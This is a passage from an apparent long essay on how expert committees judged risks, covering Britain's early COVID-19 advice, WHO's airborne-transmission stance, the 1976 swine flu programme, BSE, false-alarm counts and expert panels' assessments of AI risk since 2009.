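As long as nothing changes, cases then multiply by 2^(t/T) over any period of t days.

The government at first assumed in its forecasts that cases would double every five days. According to *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020), the Imperial College modeller Neil Ferguson gave a new estimate of 4.3 days on 17 March, and ten days later a minister announced that cases were doubling every three to four days. Even small differences in doubling time compound. The table starts from 590 cases, the number Britain had reported by 12 March.

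| Doubling time | Growth in two weeks | 590 cases become | Growth missed if data are six days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7-fold | 4,100 | 2.3-fold |
| 4 days | 11-fold | 6,700 | 2.8-fold |
| 3 days | 25-fold | 15,000 | 4-fold |

The official count two weeks later was 11,658, which implies a doubling time of a little over three days. This is only a rough check, because Britain had meanwhile stopped testing most people outside hospital. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Whitty recalled how hard it was to convey that a few hundred cases and ten deaths would become very large numbers extremely quickly.

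The error mattered because it made ministers think they had time to spare. Suppose hospitals will be full after five more doublings. A planner who thinks cases double every five days expects this in 25 days. New restrictions take two to three weeks to reduce admissions to intensive care, so the planner thinks it is safe to wait at least four days. If cases are actually doubling every three days, hospitals will be full in 15 days, and the planner has at most one day left to act and may already be six days late.

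SAGE's advice changed in steps. According to the minutes of its 5 March meeting, *Thirteenth meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), SAGE saw no scientific reason to abandon containment, the attempt to find and isolate individual cases. It supported introducing home isolation for people with symptoms and their households within one to two weeks, and wider isolation roughly two weeks after that.

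On 13 March SAGE realised that its data were five to seven days behind and that Britain had more cases than it had thought. It corrected its estimate of the epidemic's size but not of its speed, and the minutes, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), still describe "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak". Three days later, in the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), it advised more social distancing as soon as possible. On 20 March the modellers agreed, in SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days.

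Better evidence of the epidemic's growth was available abroad. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021), Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues found that confirmed cases in Europe had doubled about every three days before governments intervened, while most early publications gave five to seven days. British modellers had some reason to distrust foreign case counts, which also rise when a country tests more people. But more testing could not explain the rise in Italy's intensive-care admissions, which were doubling every two to three days.

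The late data did more harm than the time SAGE spent reaching agreement. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that seeking consensus caused a delay of at most two days. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulation in which officials adjust restrictions as case counts change. Cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80%, with slightly milder restrictions on average. A real epidemic would be messier, but the simulation suggests that Britain needed faster testing more than better forecasts.

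### A plan for influenza

Britain's 2011 pandemic plan was written for influenza. It was based on the expectation that the spread would not be stopped, so it called for treating the sick and spreading out the cases. SAGE was still thinking this way in early March 2020. If the aim is to flatten a single wave, strict measures can come too early as well as too late, so advisers have to know where the country is on the epidemic curve, and SAGE did not. Vallance later said that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer, BBC News reported.

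Because the UK had planned for influenza, none of its four nations had a testing and tracing system that it could expand quickly. Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracking outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019–20. The government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace.

In its report on preparedness, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. It criticised ministers for not challenging their advisers enough, and found that groupthink had weakened the advice. Planners were sensible to put influenza first, since it had caused most of the previous century's pandemics. But two other coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and planners missed that warning when they prepared for nothing else.

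### Scientists' errors and ministers' delay

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* described government decision-making as "too little, too late". The Inquiry found that all four UK governments had lacked urgency and that the lockdown of 23 March should have started a week earlier.

The minutes suggest a more even division of blame. Had the government followed SAGE's 5 March timetable exactly, it would have begun the wider isolation between 26 March and 2 April, after the actual lockdown. SAGE first asked for faster action on 16 March, and Johnson told people that day to avoid unnecessary contact. To lock down that same day, as the Inquiry would have preferred, he would have had to go further than his scientists advised. The scientists and their poor data were therefore responsible for much of the delay before 16 March, and ministers for most of the delay in the following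 week.

Ministers were also at fault before 16 March. They had set no clear objectives, and the health department had given misleading assurances that the country was ready. Ministers also had a good estimate of how deadly the virus was. By the start of March, the modellers thought about 1% of infected people would die and up to 80% of the population might catch the virus, which meant more than 500,000 deaths if nobody acted. Antibody surveys later supported a death rate close to 1% for the first wave.

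The autumn of 2020 is a clearer case, because testing had improved and the advice was plainer. On 21 September SAGE put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown at the top of a list of measures for the government to consider. Johnson, who had met dissenting scientists on 20 September, considered the advice but rejected it in favour of weaker restrictions. England locked down again on 5 November. The Inquiry thinks a circuit breaker might have shortened the second lockdown or even prevented it. That is uncertain, because Wales tried a two-week version in late October and cases there soon rose again.

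He had to decide without a proper estimate of the costs. A Treasury paper called the economic effects of a circuit breaker "catastrophic" but did not analyse the effects of not having one. There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury's chief economist told the Inquiry that nobody had estimated the cost of any lockdown in jobs or output. In terms of the cost-loss rule, ministers had the modellers' estimates of L but no estimate of C.

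### The estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Tanner (2025), in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*, reports that this would have been a 48% reduction, which implies a total of about 48,000 deaths. Ferguson's team at Imperial College produced the estimate by fitting a transmission model to English data such as hospital admissions and deaths, then running it again with the earlier lockdown date.

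If infections had doubled every three and a half days until 23 March, starting the lockdown a week earlier would have cut them by three-quarters. A 48% cut corresponds to infections doubling only about once in that week, probably because many people had begun to stay at home before the law required it.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. A commentary in UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry would not consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Ferguson had also advised the government in March 2020, so his team was estimating the consequences of a decision he had played a part in.

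In a more technical objection, the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before 23 March. If he is right, the voluntary measures of 16 March did much to reduce infections. This weakens the case for a compulsory lockdown more than the case for speed, because starting the voluntary measures a week earlier would also have saved many lives. The Inquiry accepts that earlier restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown unnecessary.

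The count also stops on 1 July. Some people who survived the first wave would have died in the second, while others would have lived until the first vaccinations in December. Acting a week earlier would very probably have prevented many thousands of deaths, but the figure of 23,000 depends heavily on the model, and the Inquiry's summary gives no range for it.

### Whether the virus was airborne

WHO took much longer to correct a mistake about how the virus spread. On 28 March 2020 it announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It said the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground, so people should wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart.

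The infection-control specialists who advised WHO usually divided exhaled particles into two kinds, with a boundary at five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). They expected larger particles to drop quickly, and used the word "airborne" only for a few diseases, such as measles, that spread over long distances. Physicists who studied aerosols knew that the boundary was in the wrong place. In still air, a five-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. Only particles of around 100 micrometres fall that far within seconds.

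In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the airborne-infection researcher Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread and recommend better ventilation. Within days WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public advice did not clearly describe airborne transmission until 2021, and in 2024 it published new terminology that dropped the old size boundary between droplets and aerosols.

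WHO's advisers had some evidence for their position. People with COVID-19 infected far fewer others than people with measles did, and the people closest to a patient faced the greatest risk. But airborne particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, as cigarette smoke is near a smoker. On 10 March, 61 people attended a choir rehearsal in Washington state. One singer had symptoms, and 52 of the others later fell ill.

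The specialists wanted strong proof before changing the advice. But by the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance of airborne spread justified telling people to open windows, a precaution with few drawbacks. High-grade masks for every health worker were scarce and expensive in March 2020, so recommending them required better evidence. WHO could have advised ventilation months before scientists settled the argument. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist at the time, later said WHO should have acted much sooner.

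By March 2020, Japanese advisers were already warning people against closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. The British government's slogan in September 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space", and the government did not add "Fresh Air" until March 2021.

### Delaying the second vaccine dose

In December 2020 Britain had two COVID-19 vaccines but too few doses, and a new variant was spreading fast. Volunteers in the main trial of Pfizer's vaccine had received two doses three weeks apart. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advised giving a first dose to as many vulnerable people as possible, and the government then allowed up to 12 weeks between doses.

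Delaying second doses allowed more people to get a first dose. Suppose, to use invented figures, that two doses give 95% protection and one gives 80%. If everyone vaccinated would otherwise have fallen ill, a clinic with 100 doses can prevent about 47 cases by giving 50 people two doses each, or 80 cases by giving 100 people one each. While doses are scarce, the delay is worthwhile if one dose gives more than half the protection of two and that protection lasts until the second dose.

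Nobody had tested whether protection from a single dose would last. Pfizer pointed out that it had no data beyond 21 days, the British Medical Association objected to changing existing appointments, and WHO's vaccine advisers would accept a gap between doses of no more than six weeks. The British committee relied on early trial results and on experience with other vaccines, in which a longer gap seldom weakens the final response.

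Later data supported Britain's decision to delay second vaccine doses. In one British study of people over 80, peak antibody levels were about three and a half times as high after a 12-week gap as after a three-week gap. Modellers at Imperial College estimated in 2023 that the delay had prevented about 10,000 deaths in England by September 2021. Imperial had advised the government, and its estimate relies on a model, but the antibody results do not depend on that estimate. When the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, a single dose gave only about 33% protection against symptoms, and the government shortened the gap to eight weeks. The original decision was risky, but it was well reasoned and easy to reverse.

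### School closures and Sweden

Britain closed its schools to most pupils on 20 March 2020. Children spread influenza readily, so closing schools made sense in an influenza plan. Children with COVID-19 were rarely very ill, and nobody knew how much they spread the virus. SPI-M-O expected school closures to take one or two weeks longer than other measures to reduce intensive-care admissions.

Sweden kept schools open for pupils under 16 and moved older pupils to online lessons, so researchers could compare the two groups. Parents of children in the open schools had 17% higher odds of testing positive than parents of slightly older children at home. Teachers in open schools had about twice the odds of teachers who taught online. Closing schools therefore reduced infections, though the effect on families was modest.

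The harm done by school closures became clear slowly. A 2023 review of 42 studies from 15 countries found that pupils had lost about a third of a school year's learning. Tests of young Swedish readers, however, showed no loss. The first closures were defensible because governments knew so little about the virus or the harm to children. Long closures in 2021 are harder to defend, because by then governments could have weighed the risk from the virus against that harm. In its March 2026 response to the Inquiry, the UK Government listed a failure to take the impact on children seriously enough.

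Sweden's policy is still disputed. Its Public Health Agency, where Anders Tegnell was state epidemiologist, relied mostly on voluntary measures, and ministers largely followed its advice. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had about five times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Denmark and about ten times as many as Norway. The agency overestimated immunity. Its modellers calculated that about a quarter of Stockholm's population would have caught the virus by 1 May, but only about 7% tested positive for antibodies around that time. Antibodies take weeks to appear, but that delay does not entirely explain the gap.

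Sweden's record looks much better over the three years from 2020 to 2022. By most estimates, its excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) were among the lowest in Europe and close to those of its neighbours. Britain did worse despite its lockdowns, but it locked down late and Swedes reduced their contacts without orders, so the comparison does not show that lockdowns were useless. In 2022 Sweden's own commission of inquiry judged that the voluntary approach had been broadly right, but that the country should have acted earlier and more strictly in the spring of 2020. That judgment seems fair, because many of the people who died that spring were in care homes and, with earlier action, might have lived to receive a vaccine.

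### Membership, minutes and "following the science"

Vallance and Whitty chose SAGE's first participants quickly, mostly from people they knew or people who had worked on earlier emergencies. Leon Danon, a modeller, told the Inquiry that teams from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had dominated SPI-M-O, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. Whitty warned that adding every possible group would leave less room for debate. Hallett proposes recruiting before the next emergency, by keeping a register of willing experts that anyone can apply to join.

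SAGE also wrote up its meetings as a consensus, as a 2010 review of Britain's response to swine flu had recommended, so that ministers would receive a single statement of the science. This meant ministers didn't have to deal with disputes between experts, but the minutes left out dissenting views. Mark Woolhouse, another modeller, thought this gave ministers too narrow a set of options. SAGE occasionally recorded how confident it was in a statement, and Whitty later said it should have done so from the start. If the early March minutes had marked the doubling time as low-confidence, ministers might have asked what would happen if the estimate was wrong.

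Other scientists could not question SAGE's advice, because its minutes were secret until 29 May 2020. WHO had similarly withheld the names of its influenza advisers in 2009. In response to SAGE's secrecy, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. Vallance later agreed that SAGE should have published from the beginning. Whitty also favoured publishing advice by default, but was more cautious about names, because some members and their families suffered abuse after the members were named.

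Ministers said they were "following the science", or some version of the phrase, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for decisions that also involved economics and politics. It also made SAGE's view seem settled when its estimates were changing from week to week.

In the autumn of 2020 the modellers drafted worst-case scenarios, which describe what could happen if nobody acts. The government used them publicly to justify the second lockdown. When deaths stayed below those levels, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a failed forecast, although the scenarios were not forecasts and no longer applied once the lockdown began.

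## How often committees raise false alarms and how often they miss real dangers

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to control. The first was published in 2001, and its cases included overfishing, asbestos and mad cow disease. In each case, governments had done too little in response to an early warning.

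The first volume's editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which a government had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable ones. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of that volume, Maynard found this very odd and asked how anyone could recognise such a case. If a company drops a promising drug because of a worrying laboratory test, for example, nobody will ever learn whether the drug would have hurt people.

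### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which someone had accused a government of overreacting. They found 88 by searching the literature and interviewing experts, though most came from four publications.

They accepted a case as a false alarm if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave "high confidence", which they defined as at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. For that evidence they turned first to reviews by international panels, then to national bodies, and only then to individual studies. They were therefore judging old alarms largely by the verdicts of later expert committees.

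| Classification | Cases | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critics overlooked other harms | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in bacon |
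| False alarm | 4 | Both conditions are met | Saccharin |

Saccharin carried an American warning label from 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. The FDA was slow to allow irradiated food. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted in case a blight ruined the harvest again, but the blight came back milder. The fourth case was the 1976 swine influenza programme.

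Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of false alarms should not deter governments from justified precautions.

### Objections to the count

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the count in a 2007 journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they had labelled many uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. He argued that these criteria could have led them to miss false alarms.

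The definition of a false alarm also favours precaution, because any serious doubt keeps a case off the list. The four false alarms make up about 5% of the 88 cases. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the share would be 41%. The evidence on some of the unsettled cases has since become clearer. In 2024, a review commissioned by WHO found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. But in 2023, WHO's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans, and "Teflon causes health problems" was also among the 32.

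The requirement that a government acted excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, so the warning was false. It still did harm, because some British parents refused the vaccine even though health agencies never stopped recommending it.

Hansen and Tickner also applied their criteria unevenly. They decided that nuclear power was not a false alarm, partly because people who disputed its critics had ignored radioactive waste and the cost of electricity. But they counted food irradiation as a false alarm by considering only consumers' health and setting aside possible dangers to workers. Under the standard they used for nuclear power, only three false alarms would remain.

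The choice of cases limits the evidence on both false alarms and missed warnings. Critics of regulation nominated the 88 alleged false alarms and presumably put forward their best examples, so it matters that so few were clear. But a list of famous scares leaves out products that nobody developed and pointless rules that nobody challenged. The missed warnings used for comparison come from collections whose editors chose them because harm had followed. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. Their work is good evidence that many well-known cases were wrongly called false alarms, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare.

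It also does not measure the performance of committees, because the 88 cases concern alarms and government action regardless of who gave the advice. Among the four accepted cases, a committee's contribution is clearest in the swine influenza case.

### Swine influenza in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

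When the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices met in March 1976, its members had several reasons to fear a swine flu epidemic. New strains often appeared at the end of one influenza season and returned in force the next, and none had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. One theory held that epidemics came every 11 years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and another that virulent strains returned after 60 or 70 years. Both theories rested on very few epidemics, and the 11-year cycle was inferred from only two intervals.

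Most of those present wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One member, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, thought distributing it would then take too long. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks. Sencer and a few members discussed this serious objection during a break, but the full committee never properly debated storing the vaccine.

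President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, after leading scientists had unanimously backed it at a meeting. Some of them felt he had already decided. Soon afterwards, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

Vaccination began in October. By mid-December the government had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and less than one per million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme. Later studies estimated roughly one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 in all. The government also faced more than 4,100 lawsuits, and the damages and legal costs probably about equalled the $100 million it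 had spent directly on the programme.

At the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) examined the decision to vaccinate against swine flu in *The Swine Flu Affair*. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the disease never reappeared. In his introduction to the book, Califano recalls that within two weeks of taking office he had to decide whether to release influenza vaccine that the government had been withholding since the reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. By then, the false alarm had disrupted protection against ordinary influenza.

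Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the advisers for trusting theories based on thin evidence too much, for deciding more in March than they had to, and for not presenting the uncertainties in a way that prepared anyone to reconsider. They did not blame the advisers for failing to foresee that the virus would vanish. Making a vaccine and injecting it are separate decisions, and in 1976 they could have been six months apart. Sencer said that officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but the advisers had never set conditions for stopping it. The chapter *Reflections* opens with a 1977 recommendation from Congress's audit office that the health department should fix dates in advance for a formal review when it acts on very limited data.

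### The Southwood report on mad cow disease

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). Cattle were catching it from feed containing the ground-up remains of other cattle. In 1988 the government asked Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party of four on what the disease might mean for animals and people. None of the four specialized in this type of disease.

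The Southwood committee reasoned from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People in Britain had been eating sheep with scrapie for more than two centuries without any known harm, so if BSE was scrapie in a new host, it would probably be harmless to people too. The Southwood report, published in February 1989, called it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health, but added in the next sentence that if this judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

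The working party did advise the government to destroy cattle with symptoms, which began in 1988, and its report recommended keeping certain offal out of baby food. It did not recommend this for other food, although cattle carry the infection for years before they show symptoms. Ministers were more cautious, and in November 1989 they banned brain, spinal cord and several other tissues from all human food.

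In public, ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years and usually left out the warning that followed it. In May 1990, a few days after vets announced that a pet cat had caught a similar disease, the chief medical officer said everyone could eat beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

The reassurance also made the precautions seem less important to the people carrying them out. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found that nearly half of the slaughterhouses visited were handling the banned offal badly. The working party had expected 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle, but Britain eventually confirmed more than 180,000, partly because feed mills kept contaminating cattle feed after the government banned the dangerous ingredient.

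On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain. Many of them had probably eaten infected tissue before Southwood's group reported in 1989, so better advice then would not have saved everyone. One critic of regulation still called BSE a false alarm in 2000. Hansen and Tickner's list classes the case as "jury still out", although more than 170 people in Britain had died by 2013.

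The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, investigated what had gone wrong. It had to judge the government's response "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time". The same standard is the fair way to judge whether a committee was too cautious. The government published the inquiry's report on 26 October 2000, according to Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000).

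Phillips and his colleagues found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote and had feared that the public would overreact. Most of their measures were sensible, but many came late or were poorly enforced, and the campaign of reassurance was a mistake. Phillips and his colleagues considered the comparison with scrapie reasonable, though it proved wrong. They criticised Southwood's group for not advising measures to protect people from cattle that were infected but still looked healthy. They also found that others had cited the group's provisional opinion as if it were scientifically certain.

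In a lecture the following year, Phillips said that one lesson of the affair was to take care in using expert advisory committees (reported by the Foundation for Science and Technology, 2001). By then the government had issued guidelines and codes of practice for such committees.

### Two first estimates and the need to revise them

In March 1976 President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for swine flu vaccination. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, so vaccination was worth its cost if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2% (the cost-loss threshold, C/L), or 4% if the vaccine would have prevented only half the loss. An expert at the time could reasonably have put the chance above 4%, so the programme does not look overcautious, even though it looks like a false alarm.

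The Guillain-Barré cases do not change this conclusion much. If doctors had vaccinated all 200 million Americans, the syndrome would have affected about 2,000 people and, at the death rate in the first reports, killed about 110. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000.

For BSE, suppose that keeping suspect tissue out of food and policing slaughterhouses strictly would have cost £50 million, and that the worst outcome was 50,000 deaths. Both figures are invented. British transport planners then valued preventing a death at about £500,000, so L is £25 billion and the threshold is 1 in 500. "Most unlikely" might mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, so a minister could not tell which side of the threshold the working party was on. The working party's estimate may have been fair on the evidence of 1989, but it was wrong to treat a low probability as decisive when the possible loss was so large and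 the precautions were fairly cheap.

New evidence soon arrived in both cases. The table shows how much it could have changed the first estimates, again with invented probabilities.

| | Swine influenza | BSE in people |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of the danger | 10% | 1% |
| New evidence | No further outbreak by October 1976 | A cat catches a similar disease in 1990 |
| Chance of this evidence if the danger is real | 20% | 50% |
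| Chance of this evidence if it is not | 100% | 5% |
| Revised estimate | 2% | 9% |

The last figure follows from a hypothetical set of 1,000 cattle diseases like BSE. Ten can infect people, and five of those also appear in a cat. About 50 of the other 990 appear in a cat. If a cat falls ill, the chance that the disease can infect people is therefore 5 in 55, or about 9%.

Swine influenza at first seemed ten times likelier than BSE to be a danger, but eventually seemed the less likely of the two. A committee that revised a poor first estimate would have done better than one that stood by a good one. A review in October 1976 might still have favoured vaccination, since the government had already paid for the vaccine, but officials would have had to argue the case again with better evidence. If Southwood's group had written that infection in a species not known to catch scrapie would undermine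 its reasoning, ministers would have had to reconsider when a cat was found to be infected. Government advisers did discuss the cat, but saw no reason to withdraw the reassurance about beef.

How easily a step can be reversed also matters. A government can use a stored vaccine later or lift a ban on offal, but it cannot undo injections already given or exposure to infected tissue. The 1976 advisers committed the country to vaccination months before the injections had to begin. In 1989 the irreversible step was to let people go on eating tissue from infected cattle, and a strict ban would have left time to learn more. Waiting can also be risky, which was Sencer's objection to storing the vaccine.

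### Why nobody knows the error rates

Calculating how often committees err would require a count of the times they were right, but heeded warnings and correct reassurances leave little trace.

Missed dangers are easier to discover than false alarms, and this can greatly distort the record. Suppose committees consider 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are dangerous. They warn of 80 of these and miss 20, and they raise false alarms about 100 of the 900 harmless ones. That is five false alarms for every missed danger. All 20 missed dangers become known because people get hurt, but only one false alarm in 20 is ever exposed. A historian would therefore find 20 missed dangers and five false alarms, and might conclude that committees are too complacent.

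Even the true ratio of false alarms to missed dangers would not show whether committees should warn less often, because that also depends on how much is lost each time. If each precaution causes a loss of 1 and each missed danger a loss of 200, the 100 false alarms cause a total loss of 100 and the 20 missed dangers cause 4,000. Hansen and Tickner's advice not to fear false alarms could therefore be right even if their count of false alarms is far too low. But if each precaution causes a loss of 50, the false alarms cause a total loss of 5,000 and become the bigger problem.

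A fair sample of cases would avoid this problem. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks researchers need a representative sample of policies to test the claim that Europe regulates more cautiously than the United States. He and his colleagues listed nearly 3,000 risks and compared European and American regulation on a random sample of 100. But they measured how strict the rules were, not whether they were right.

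Drug approvals come closest to a complete record of risk judgments and their outcomes. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. After approval, 71 (32%) had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice, though only three were withdrawn. The 32% is not an estimate of how often committees on new technologies miss dangers, because those committees rarely have the trial data that regulators see before approving a drug. The record also covers only missed dangers and not false alarms, because it leaves out drugs that the FDA did not approve.

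## What expert panels have said about AI since 2009

Artificial intelligence is a somewhat fairer test of expert committees than cases that became famous because they ended badly. Since 2009, six groups of researchers or officials have assessed its dangers and published their conclusions before anyone knew the outcome. Some of their claims have already proved right or wrong, while others could remain unsettled for decades.

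### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, nearly all of them AI researchers, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. After several months of emails and calls, the panel met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

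A subgroup of the AAAI panel considered whether people could lose control of intelligent machines, and whether there might be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical of an explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. The panel judged these outcomes to be of "low likelihood" but gave no probability or time period. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more carefully before judging its likelihood. The document is an interim summary by the two chairs, so readers cannot tell how many members disagreed.

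The panel took some other dangers more seriously. It warned that future viruses and worms might learn about people and organisations over long periods and then do costly damage in secret. It advised researchers to work on defences before criminals tried this. It also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

Horvitz and Selman contrasted their situation with that of the biologists of 1975, who had to respond to a sudden advance. They described progress in AI as "relatively graceful" and said many in the field found it disappointingly slow.

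About five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman says the main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could plan and reason, but the programs had little to work on because robots could not see or hear. Deep learning changed this by training many-layered networks of simulated neurons on large amounts of data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, and many researchers had given up on them. Selman notes that the field did not predict the advance. He also recalls that in 2009 the warnings about AI came from outside the field and struck its members as alarmist.

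### Three reassuring reports in 2016 and 2017

Horvitz then proposed a hundred-year project, AI100, to Stanford University. According to AI100, the earlier panel's questions had proved too large for a single study. The project's standing committee appoints a new panel about every five years. For the first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the committee asked a panel of 17, mostly AI researchers, how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030.

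In 2016, the study panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future. It also thought that each application of AI needed years of specialised work, and that self-driving vehicles might soon be commonplace.

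A month later, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Government officials wrote it after holding public workshops and inviting comments. They accepted what they took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, was at least decades away. They argued that long-term fears should have little effect on current policy, because the best near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those fears were justified. But they asked companies to tell the government if important milestones were approaching.

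The Pentagon asked the JASON group four questions about AGI, including whether the necessary breakthroughs had occurred. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered, "Generally speaking, no." The group saw a revolution in deep learning but not in AGI, and advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI. It added that most computer scientists thought talk of existential threats "at best uninformed". JASON itself warned that deep networks failed in ways people could not easily anticipate, and that engineers had no mature methods for verifying them.

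The agreement among these three reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been fully independent. Five of the 17 AI100 authors had sat on the 2009 panel. JASON quoted the AI100 passage about the lack of an imminent threat and took most of its briefings from academics.

Readers also tended to find more reassurance in the reports than the panels had given. In its summary of JASON's study, the Federation of American Scientists said a robot revolt was "far over the horizon" and suggested it might always be fiction. JASON had described the state of research in 2016 but had not forecast later decades.

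An AI catastrophe that is not imminent can still have a substantial chance of happening later. Suppose the chance is 0.1% a year for ten years and 2% a year for the next twenty. The total chance is about 1% over the first decade but 34% over the thirty years. A panel asked to look only ten years ahead could truthfully call the danger remote. But if safety research takes fifteen years to produce usable methods, a government would have to start funding it during that first decade.

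### The panels of 2021 and 2026

Michael Littman of Brown University led the second AI100 panel, which also had 17 members, almost half of them social scientists. The panel answered 14 questions, 12 of which the organisers intended to ask again every five years. Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says the panel did not envisage superintelligent machines taking over the world. The dangers the panel named included fake videos, automated propaganda, and officials who trust a biased system because it seems neutral. The report came out in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

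Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the third panel, which had 12 members and reported on 10 November 2026. It took a different view of the danger. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists 12 main conclusions, including that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people had predicted where AI would be today.

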